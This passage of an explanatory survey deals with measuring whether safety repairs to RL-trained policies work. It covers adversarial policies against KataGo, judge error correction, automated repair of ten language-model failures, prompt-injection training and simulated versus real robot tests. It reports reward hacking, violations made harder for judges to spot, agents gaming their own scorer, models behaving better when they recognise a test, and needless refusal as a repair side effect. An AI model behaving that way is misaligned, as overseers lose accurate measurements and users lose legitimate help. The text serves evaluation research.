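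If the repaired policy exactly reproduces the recorded runs, unsafe behaviour has not moved into those runs, but it may have moved into situations that nobody recorded. The paper does not claim that its updates never make anything worse. A recorded success may also have been a near miss, in which case reproducing it exactly keeps the danger. In a random environment, a single rerun is not enough to show that the policy has kept an ability.

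### Go as a test of repaired policies

None of these tests involves an opponent who looks for new weaknesses after the repair, but experiments on programs that play Go do. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in visits. It needs only about 64 visits per move to play at a superhuman level.

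A lost game of Go is a harmless but useful substitute for a safety failure. The result is unambiguous and easy to count. A superhuman program that loses to an opponent amateurs can beat has made a serious mistake that nobody would expect from its average performance.

The comparison has limits. The attackers in these experiments train specifically to beat one program, so their win rate is closer to the result of a falsifier than to a violation rate in use. A win rate of 90 per cent does not mean that the program loses 90 per cent of its ordinary games. Winning is also the whole purpose of a Go program, whereas a robot can often avoid harm by doing less of its job.

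Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result. The patched program was about as strong as before, and the trick no longer worked.

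An attacker trained against the patched program found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded and captured the ring. This cyclic attack won 95.7 per cent of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. It also won 72 per cent of games against the unpatched program, even at 10 million visits, so the patch had not caused the weakness.

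### Three defences and their new attackers

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences against the cyclic attack. KataGo's developers had introduced the first in December 2022. They set at most a few tenths of a per cent of the program's practice games to begin from positions typical of the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The defender played 18 per cent of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

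The third defence was to train a new program with a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and some people suspected that this made it evaluate large rings wrongly. Tseng and colleagues instead used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This tests that explanation of the weakness, though it does not repair an existing policy.

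In the table, a known attacker is one from before the defence, and a new attacker is one trained against the finished program. All attackers used 600 visits per move.

| Program | Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New, gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New, cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
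| KataGo, December 2023 | Same cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Known, gift | 512 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Known, cyclic | 4,096 | 3% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New, cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Same new attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round defender | New, last in the series | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine-round defender | Same attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round defender | New, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
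| Nine-round defender | Same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | New, cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 results are the clearest example of why a developer has to rebuild the tests. KataGo's developers had added positions from the two earlier attackers to its training, and those attackers' win rates fell from 91 to 0 per cent and from 65 to 3 per cent. Any test built from known attacks would have shown an almost complete repair. A new attacker, trained with 9 per cent as much computing power as KataGo, then won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

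Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different size, shape or group of stones inside it. A human player would defend against all of them in the same way, by capturing the small group before the ring is lost. The programs seem to have learned to handle particular rings instead of the general danger. The gift attack worked differently, leading KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then prevented it from capturing one back.

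However, these weaknesses may have existed before the repair. KataGo's main developer found that older versions also misjudged the gift positions. The attacker trained against the May 2024 version also won 35 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits, more than the attacker trained against that version did. The repair had removed the known attacks but left other existing weaknesses in place. A developer who didn't run the new attackers against the old program could mistake these weaknesses for failures caused by the repair.

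The amount of search can change whether a repair appears to have worked. The separately trained attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. More search protected the defender against this attacker, but the last attacker in the series still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The programs before and after a repair therefore need to be compared at the same search budget, and preferably at several. The vision transformer needed about 32,768 visits to reach the level of top human players, so its result at 512 visits is for a much weaker program.

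A low win rate can also mean that the attacker is weak. In rounds five, six and eight of the nine-round defence, the new attackers did poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat, which made those defenders look safer. But the final attacker could beat every defender in the series, so if Tseng and colleagues had stopped after round eight, they could have reported a success. They concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

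The nine-round defence also made the program worse at ordinary Go. The original KataGo beat the defended program in 66 per cent of games when both had 4,096 visits. The Blocksworld policy that became safer but reached its goal less often had a similar loss of ability.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes *ResTNet*, a later design that combines convolutional and transformer layers, and tests it against the cyclic attacker of Wang and colleagues. According to Tseng and colleagues, the combined network beats a convolutional one of similar size and is less vulnerable to a set of cyclic positions, but still misjudges some of them. The May 2024 results show that doing better against known attacks is weak evidence about what a newly trained attacker would find.

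Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took much less computing power than finding new ones. In the nine-round defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. They suggest developing ways to find attacks with less computing power, so that a program can train against many more of them. Another option is to keep updating the program while attackers are learning to beat it. However, each update would be another repair, and earlier test results might not apply to the updated program.

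## How is unsafe behaviour scored in language models trained by reinforcement learning?

To score whether a language model has deceived a user or cheated on a task, a person or another program has to read what the model wrote and did. This is harder than deciding who lost a game of Go, which the rules settle, because a model can deceive or cheat in any number of wordings. Both kinds of judge make mistakes, and repairing the model can change how many they make. A lower violation rate may therefore mean that the model behaves better, or only that its violations have become harder to recognise.

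### Text and tool calls as actions

A language model chooses each action based on its context, which is all the text it can currently read: its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. For scoring, counting a whole message or tool call as one action is more useful than counting each word or piece of a word. A tool call is text that another program carries out, such as an instruction to open a file or send an email. The tool call's result goes into the context, and the model acts again. An episode is one conversation or task.

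The context is only what the model observes, not the full state of its environment. For example, an attacker might have hidden an instruction, known as a prompt injection, in an email that the model has not yet opened.

Yin, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* that an agent (here, a language model that acts through tools) can leak private information and still finish with a harmless-looking reply. To score an agent, evaluators therefore need to examine the whole episode and the state in which the agent left files, accounts and other records.

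### Three ways to score reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the intended task. Suppose a model must fix a faulty sorting function and earns a reward of 1 if the function passes five tests. It could write a function that recognises the five test inputs and returns stored answers, or it could edit the tests. Either way, it earns the same reward as it would for fixing the function, so counting hacks requires evidence other than the reward.

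A program can check whether the model changed the test file. Such a check gives the same result every time and takes very little compute, but it catches only the hacks its author foresaw. For example, it misses a model that alters the program that runs the tests. Running the model's function on new inputs exposes hard-coded answers, but a function with an ordinary bug can also fail on those inputs.

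A human rater can read the code a model writes and recognise a trick that nobody foresaw. But raters are slow and expensive, they sometimes disagree, and they can overlook two suspicious lines in a thousand.

A model judge is a second language model that reads the episode and a written description of the violation, then returns a verdict or a score. It can read far more episodes than people can, but its mistakes may follow a pattern.

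*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within set boundaries under pressure to reach a goal, combines a program check with a judge. If the program finds violations in a share m of episodes and the judge flags a share q of the rest, the combined rate is m + (1 − m)q. With m at 5 per cent and q at 10 per cent, this is 14.5 per cent. The judge flags too many episodes, so *ScopeBench* also calculates a rate corrected for the judge's errors. If the judge caught 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flagged 8 per cent of safe episodes, the corrected rate would be 7.3 per cent.

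### How judge errors distort a comparison

A judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of violations it catches. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of safe episodes it passes. If θ is the true violation rate, the judge will on average flag this share of episodes:

score = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

The first term counts real violations and the second counts false alarms. The table shows an original policy and three possible results of repairing it.

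| Policy | True rate | Violations caught | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 80% | 1% | 2.58% |
| Half as many violations | 1% | 80% | 1% | 1.79% |
| Same violations, harder to recognise | 2% | 40% | 1% | 1.78% |
| Half as many violations, more false alarms | 1% | 80% | 2% | 2.78% |

Halving the violations lowers the score by only 31 per cent, because the number of false alarms hardly changes. A repair that prevents no violations but makes them harder to recognise produces almost exactly the same score. In the last row, the repaired model commits half as many violations, but its score rises because the judge raises more false alarms, as might happen if the model discussed dangers more openly.

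A repair can unintentionally hide violations. Suppose a developer samples new episodes, half of which contain a violation, and trains the model on the episodes that the judge passes. If the judge passes 20 per cent of the violating episodes and 99 per cent of the safe ones, about 17 per cent of the training examples contain a violation that the judge missed. The training can therefore discourage violations that the judge detects while teaching the model ones that the judge misses.

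Solving the equation for θ gives a correction:

θ = (score + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which dates from 1978 and is also used to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It corrects the scores of 2.58 and 1.79 per cent to the true rates of 2 and 1 per cent. But if violations have become harder to recognise, so that the judge catches only 40 per cent of them, and the developer still assumes 80 per cent, the formula turns a score of 1.78 per cent into 0.99 per cent, and the repair appears to have halved the rate. With the correct sensitivity of 40 per cent, the formula gives 2 per cent, the same rate as before the repair.

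The correction remains valid when violations become rarer, provided that the judge's chance of an error depends only on whether an episode contains a violation. But that chance can also depend on which model is being judged. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. On mathematics, the same judge scored 0.52 and 0.40.

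Using one set of error rates for both models could reverse the result. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the corrected scores confidently ranked the less accurate model above the more accurate one. The formula divides by Se + Sp − 1, so a wrong assumption distorts the corrected score more when the judge is poor. Fiedler compared two unrelated models on correctness, not one model before and after a safety repair. A small repair may change the judge's error rates less, but a developer can confirm this only by measuring them.

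### Rechecking the judge on both policies

To recheck the judge, people need to label episodes from both policies, including episodes the judge did not flag, without knowing which policy produced each one. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 episodes from each policy.

| Episodes | Original | Half as many violations | Harder to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, real violation | 160 | 80 | 80 |
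| Flagged, false alarm | 98 | 99 | 98 |
| Passed, missed violation | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| Passed, safe | 9,702 | 9,801 | 9,702 |

The two repaired policies have the same number of real violations among their flagged episodes and almost the same number of false alarms. Only the missed violations distinguish the successful repair from the useless one. One way to estimate them has three steps:

1. Label every flagged episode from both policies.
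2. Label a random 1,000 of the episodes that the judge passed, again from both.
3. Scale up the violations in each sample to all the passed episodes, and add the real violations from step 1.

If violations have become harder to recognise, the sample should contain about 12 missed violations for the repaired policy, compared with about 4 for the original. Scaled up to all the passed episodes, these become 118 and 39, giving estimated totals of 198 and 199 violations. The repair would then have made almost no difference to the number of violations. These estimates are rough, because 12 violations in the sample are consistent with anywhere from about 60 to 205 among all the passed episodes.

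The corrected score can be just as uncertain. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. For the original policy above, with error rates estimated from 200 violations and 200 safe episodes, the interval is roughly 2 per cent plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, because almost all the episodes are safe. With 2,000 labelled safe episodes, the interval narrows to about plus or minus 0.7 points. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set first, then dividing the remaining labels between violations and safe episodes to make the interval as narrow as possible.

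### When reward hacking affects other behaviour

An accurate count of hacks can still miss some of the harm that hacking causes. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) write in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that the study demonstrated that models that learn to hack rewards in Anthropic's own training environments become emergently misaligned, meaning they also misbehave in ways that the training did not directly teach.

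A developer who repairs a model like this needs to measure more than its reward hacking. Safety training on conversations might improve the model's answers in chat without changing what it does with tools. Scoring chats and agentic tasks separately, before and after the training, would reveal such a difference.

In inoculation prompting, a proposed remedy, developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable. This is meant to stop the model from generalising from hacking to other misbehaviour, so the rate of hacking does not show whether it worked. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested the remedy outside Anthropic's training environments. A reader of their post noted that prompting the model to hack had produced the highest average rate of misalignment, which seemed to conflict with Anthropic's results. But misalignment was low on all but one of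 the evaluations and the error bars were fairly wide, and someone who replied agreed that the experiments provide little evidence about the remedy.

### Ten failures and automated repair

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, scored repairs for ten kinds of misbehaviour. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed the repairs by reading the literature, writing training methods, testing them on small open models and using the scores to improve the methods.

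The agents optimised for three to five benchmarks for each failure. Chen and colleagues hid another benchmark from them to test whether the repair worked on different material.

| Failure | Behaviour | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | Repeated pressure over several messages |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request in disguise | A new family of disguises |
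| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data | Tasks with tools |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for an unnecessary advantage | New text games |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | New occupations in a two-person scene |
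| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | A different privacy law |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the user's goal | Games that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the repair closed:

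gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. If a repair closes 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary mean is 63 per cent but the geometric mean is 43 per cent. A repair that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero, so the agents could not succeed by fixing only the easiest one.

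Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the repairs closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The top-scoring repair for each failure also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. Methods developed on the small models still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a program in which one language model invents situations that might provoke a failure and a judge rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. After repair, the average rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection but only from 7.5 to about 5.7 for deception, although the repair had closed 82 per cent of the gap on the deception benchmarks. The two scales measure different things, but the comparison suggests that the benchmarks overstated the progress on deception. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented the situations and rated the conversations,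 and people would still need to check its ratings for both policies.

Using several benchmarks was important because a repair that worked on one could fail on others. When the agents optimised only one benchmark for prompt injection, the best repair closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. Of the two related benchmarks that the agents had not used, it closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12 per cent on the other.

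### Checking repairs for side effects

Each repair also had to pass tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. Chen and colleagues rejected a repair only if the confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a repair could lower a score by about 11 points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell after all ten reported repairs, in five cases by between 9.5 and 12 points. None of these falls was large enough to fail the check, but a fall after every repair is unlikely to be due to chance. The repair for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

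Needless refusal is another side effect, and some safety benchmarks reward it because a model that refuses every request would resist every jailbreak. In an experiment with one jailbreak benchmark, methods that passed a check for needless refusal closed 29 per cent of the gap, while methods that failed it closed 80 per cent. One method in the experiments with single jailbreak benchmarks produced a model that complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests.

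The agents had the same problem when they repaired ten kinds of behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Petri measured harmful behaviour and needless refusal. The best accepted repair scored 21.6 on a scale that combines how many behaviours improved and by how much. The best rejected repair scored 48.0, but the repaired model refused too often. Of the 73 rejected repairs, 69 failed the refusal check. Because this check used the same hostile conversations as the safety score, it could miss a model that had begun to refuse everyday questions.

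Chen and colleagues also tried the method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using training data designed by a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5. The best result closed 65 per cent of the gap in Petri ratings, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. Sonnet 5 designed the data to improve those same ratings, so the result is less convincing than one from a hidden test would be.

### The comparison with human researchers

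Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception on average over several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20 per cent.

The comparison favours the agents, because they could see their scores and try again, while the researchers had up to eight hours to write an idea and could not revise it after a test. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so part of their lead may be luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability tests and scored above zero, but a researcher who could adjust a failed idea might have rescued it. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is not direct, and suggest that agents could find promising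 methods for people to refine.

A monitor found that agents hacked their reward in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or tried to mislead the program that approved their methods. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts, but the monitor could have missed other cheating.

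Misbehaviour is harder to repair this way when there is no good benchmark for it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe. The ten failures were relatively favourable cases because benchmarks for them already existed.

### Training on an agent's own failures

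Yin and colleagues take a different approach, which uses episodes in which the agent itself has failed. Copying those episodes would teach it the same mistakes, so their method, FATE, first turns them into examples of better behaviour:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and automatic checks identify its failures.
2. The same agent reads each failed episode, with feedback on what went wrong, and proposes eight corrected versions.
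3. The checks score each version on security, task completion, needless refusal and valid use of tools. Where possible, they do this by resetting the environment and running the version.
4. The method discards versions that score too low on any of the last three measures. It also discards a version if another is at least as good on all four measures and better on one.
5. The agent learns from a selection of the remaining versions, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

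The agent then repeats the process with its new failures. After two rounds, Yin and colleagues tested the agent on tasks not used in the repair. Some contained prompt injections, and others were harmful requests that the agent should refuse. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3-8B, as percentages.

| Measure | Original | Longer ordinary training | Repairs chosen for security only | FATE |
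|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the injected instruction | 81.2 | 78.1 | 55.2 | 54.0 |
| Completes the user's task despite the attack | 13.2 | 15.4 | 28.6 | 39.2 |
| Complies with a harmful request | 71.9 | 67.2 | 14.1 | 12.5 |
| Refuses a harmful request appropriately | 15.6 | 21.9 | 70.3 | 81.2 |

The longer training used the same computing budget, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement. When repairs were chosen only for security, the agent was almost as resistant to injected instructions but completed far fewer of the users' tasks. Measuring only successful attacks would have shown little difference between the two methods.

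Yin and colleagues measured needless refusal by counting how often the agent refused tasks that were harmless or that it could still complete safely. This rate fell from 10.4 to 8.2 per cent, while success on harmless tasks rose from 74.2 to 83.6 per cent. Together, the two rates are better evidence than the refusal rate alone, because an agent can also fail a harmless task without refusing it.

Yin and colleagues overstate one comparison in their abstract. They claim that FATE reduced successful attacks by 33.5 per cent and harmful compliance by 82.6 per cent compared with "strong baselines", but those figures match the comparison with the original, unrepaired model. A filter that restricts the agent's tools lowered successful attacks to 55.2 per cent, compared with 54.0 per cent for FATE. FATE's rate of harmful compliance was about 56 per cent lower than that of the best existing method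 they tested on that measure, which lets the agent reflect on earlier failures.

The repaired agent still followed injected instructions in more than half of the attacks. The test tasks were new, but the same kinds of automatic checks selected the training examples and scored the results. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that if the checks miss subtle unsafe behaviour, the training examples may contain it. The test would then miss it too.

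## Do fewer violations in tests mean fewer in use?

A repaired policy can pass a fair test with an accurate judge and still do as much harm as before once people start using it. The test may contain a different mix of situations from real use, or take place in a simulator that does not match the world. The policy may also behave better when its inputs indicate that it is being tested.

### The same policy with a different mix of tasks

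If situation i makes up a share wᵢ of all episodes, and the policy commits a violation in a share rᵢ of those, its overall violation rate is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

A repair changes the rates r. The developer chooses the shares w for the test, but users determine them afterwards.

*MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot-arm policies on six families of simulated household tasks. The table shows violation rates, calculated from the paper's counts, for two of the policies, π0 and GR00T N1.6. Both learned from safe demonstrations, but the calculation is the same for policies trained by reinforcement learning. The café and the storeroom are invented examples of where the robot might work. All figures are percentages.

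| Task | π0 violations | GR00T violations | Share in benchmark | Share in café | Share in storeroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take an object from a crowded table | 0 | 0 | 27.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Put an object in a drawer | 31.4 | 53.3 | 17.5 | 0 | 50 |
| Cover a container, then move it | 14.4 | 8.9 | 15 | 50 | 0 |
| Stack objects | 45.2 | 57.1 | 14 | 0 | 50 |
| Close a jar, then lift it | 39.7 | 37.2 | 13 | 20 | 0 |
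| Clean a container, then add food | 35.9 | 34.6 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

On the benchmark, π0 has a lower overall violation rate than GR00T, 23.8 per cent against 28.0. In the storeroom, π0's rate rises to 38.3 per cent and GR00T's to 55.2. In the café, π0's rate falls to 15.2 per cent and GR00T's to 11.9, so GR00T is the safer choice there, although neither policy has changed. GR00T's advantage with lids and jars is small enough that it could be due to chance, so the table is not good evidence that GR00T handles them better.

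A developer who knows how people will use the robot can recalculate the total, weighting each group of tasks by its share of use. This corrects for differences in how often each group occurs, but not for differences within a group. For example, when Peng and colleagues moved the objects to other places on the table, π0's violation rate on the drawer task rose from 31 to 52 per cent.

### Simulated and real robots

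Recalculating the total also assumes that each simulated rate matches the real-world rate. Peng and colleagues checked this by running three policies on a real robot arm in scenes that roughly matched the simulated ones. They used one crowded table and one drawer, then changed the colour or position of the objects. The results table gives the number of runs with a violation, out of 30.

| Scene | π0.5, simulated | π0.5, real | π0, simulated | π0, real | GR00T, simulated | GR00T, real |
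|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, usual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Table, changed | 0 | 17 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Drawer, usual | 6 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 21 |
| Drawer, changed | 4 | 19 | 6 | 14 | 9 | 4 |

At the crowded table, the three policies had no violations in 180 simulated runs. If those runs were independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate would be about 1.7 per cent. On the real robot, 57 of 180 runs (32 per cent) contained a violation. A confidence interval accounts only for random variation within the simulator, so more simulated runs would have narrowed the interval without making it more accurate for the real robot.

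Simulation predicted real success rates much better than real violation rates. Over the 12 combinations of policy and scene, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. For violation rates it was 0.09. Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe it is. They base the claim about which policy is safer on the share of runs that were both successful and safe, which depends heavily on success. By violation rate alone, GR00T was the worst of the three policies in simulation in the changed drawer scene but the best on the real robot.

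Some of the disagreement between the simulated and real results may come from how they were measured. A program scored the simulated runs, while a human operator scored the real ones. The real tests also used only one physical scene per task, with a few changes.

In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every robot-arm policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the real robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Among matched pairs of runs with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real robot. One cause was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place. The benchmark therefore treats simulated success as an upper limit on real success, while comparisons between policies still hold on the real robot. The results of Peng and colleagues suggest that the same cannot be assumed for safety.

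The choice of safety measure can also hide the gap between tests and use. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a policy to drive a small robot around obstacles, then ran it 500 times on a real robot. The collision rate was 1.7 per cent in simulation and 8.0 per cent in reality, but what they call the safety rate was almost the same, at 99.1 and 99.2 per cent.

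The safety rate is the percentage of states, rather than episodes, that count as safe. For each state, He and colleagues calculated which actions the policy might choose if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. They then simulated nine of those actions over one control step and counted the state as safe if none led to a collision. Most states on any route are far from an obstacle, so the safety rate stays high even when more routes end in a crash. In the real episodes that ended in a collision, 91.0 per cent of the states counted as safe.

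He and colleagues interpret the steady safety rate as evidence that the policy kept its safety margins in the real world. The collision rate is less favourable, though the comparison is rough. The simulated rate of 1.7 per cent could come from one collision in 60 episodes, which would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 9 per cent. The real robot was also a different model from the simulated one.

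If a repair is tested only in a simulator, the repaired policy may also rely on details the simulator gets wrong, such as a heavy bin that stays where it is. Testing the original and repaired policies on the same real scenes can reveal this. Even 30 runs of each policy would have exposed the failures at the crowded table.

### When a model recognises the test

A robot arm does not usually know whether it is being tested, but a language model may be able to tell from the text it reads. Suppose a model violates its safety requirement in 10 per cent of episodes before a repair. Afterwards, it never does so when it recognises a test, but still does so 10 per cent of the time when it does not. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests and never mistakes real use for a test, the rates after the repair are:

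- in tests: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10% = 2%
- in use: 10%

The developer sees an 80 per cent reduction in test violations, but users get no benefit. Held-out tests do not help if they are as easy to recognise as the other tests. A better judge does not help either, because the model does behave well in the tests.

Even if the developer discards every test in which the model mentions being tested, the violation rate in the remaining tests can be lower than the rate in use, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Suppose that in every 100 tests, the model mentions being tested in 20 and recognises another 60 without mentioning it. The remaining 80 tests contain two violations, a rate of 2.5 per cent, which is a quarter of the rate in use.

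The test rate can also fall because the model gets better at recognising tests. Suppose the original model has a violation rate of 10 per cent in use, but never commits a violation when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40 per cent of tests, its test rate is 6 per cent. If further training raises recognition to 80 per cent and changes nothing else, the test rate falls to 2 per cent while the rate in use stays at 10 per cent.

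### How recognisable are safety tests?

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared ordinary tests with real ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They gave complete records of both to GPT-5.2 and asked it to classify each as a test or real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the test records as tests, depending on the type of test, but only 5.38 per cent of the real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

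This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote while working. Statements that it was in an alignment test appeared in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of episodes from two groups of such tests, and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. More general reasoning about how it was being overseen or graded appeared in 62 to 76 per cent of the same test episodes, and in 0.12 per cent of real conversations.

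Occasionally mistaking real conversations for tests makes little difference to a model's violation rate in use. If the model in the earlier example made this mistake in 5 per cent of real conversations, and behaved perfectly in those, its violation rate in use would still be 9.5 per cent.

Some developers now report this comparison for their own tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that stated recognition was about as common in most of its safety tests as in real use. The exception was the jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak. The report suggests that such remarks may help the model resist, and a real attacker could prompt them too. A low rate of stated recognition is reassuring, but it does not rule out unstated recognition.

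What makes a model recognise a test also matters. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of the UK AI Security Institute's own work with a coding agent to separate the effects of the task from those of the environment. If an unusual task makes the model suspect a test, the same task would probably make it suspicious in real use too, so the test remains representative. If a fake file system causes the suspicion, the model would not have that suspicion in real use and might not behave as well.

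### Does recognition change behaviour?

If a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, recognition doesn't distort the results. Researchers can check this by suppressing the recognition and running the test again. One method, steering, alters the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from stating that it was being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this made the model more likely, in some cases, to take misaligned actions in situations designed to tempt it.

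*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines this question for one kind of repair, training models not to scheme. Scheming means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. The models often mentioned the evaluation in their reasoning, and removing this awareness reliably increased misbehaviour, according to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026). Some of the good behaviour in those tests therefore occurred because the models recognised that they were being tested.

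Training can also change how often a model recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that in the same study, the rate at which models said they recognised a test rose with reinforcement learning. One large increase followed capability training that included no anti-scheming training. A model that has had more reinforcement learning may therefore score better partly because it recognises more tests, as in the example where the rate fell from 6 to 2 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), who worked on the study, write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

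To estimate how much of an improvement comes from recognition, a developer has to suppress recognition in both the original and the repaired model. The rates below are invented.

| Model | Ordinary test | Recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 12% |
| Repaired | 2% | 8% |

Violations fall by 80 per cent in the ordinary test, but by only a third, from 12 to 8 per cent, when test recognition is suppressed. Comparing the repaired model's 8 per cent with the original's 10 per cent in the ordinary test would understate the repair's effect, because the original also behaved slightly better when it recognised a test.

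Steering may have other effects, such as making the model generally more careless. Steering by the same amount in an unrelated direction would help rule this out. Another check is to start with a model whose behaviour in use is already known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting its activations made it behave in the test as it did with real users. This shows the method can work, although a difference trained into a model may be easier to remove than one that arose by itself.

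*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that stating awareness of a test had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved. Aranguri and Bloom, by contrast, found that it made Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, refuse more requests on one safety benchmark. In a third study, models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without stating that they recognised a test. The effect therefore seems to vary between models and tests, and a model's statements don't fully show whether it has recognised a test.

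*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

### Tests built from real conversations

Tests made from real use can reduce both problems, because they contain the situations people actually bring to the model and few signs of a test. The method of Williams and colleagues, called deployment simulation, has four steps:

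1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
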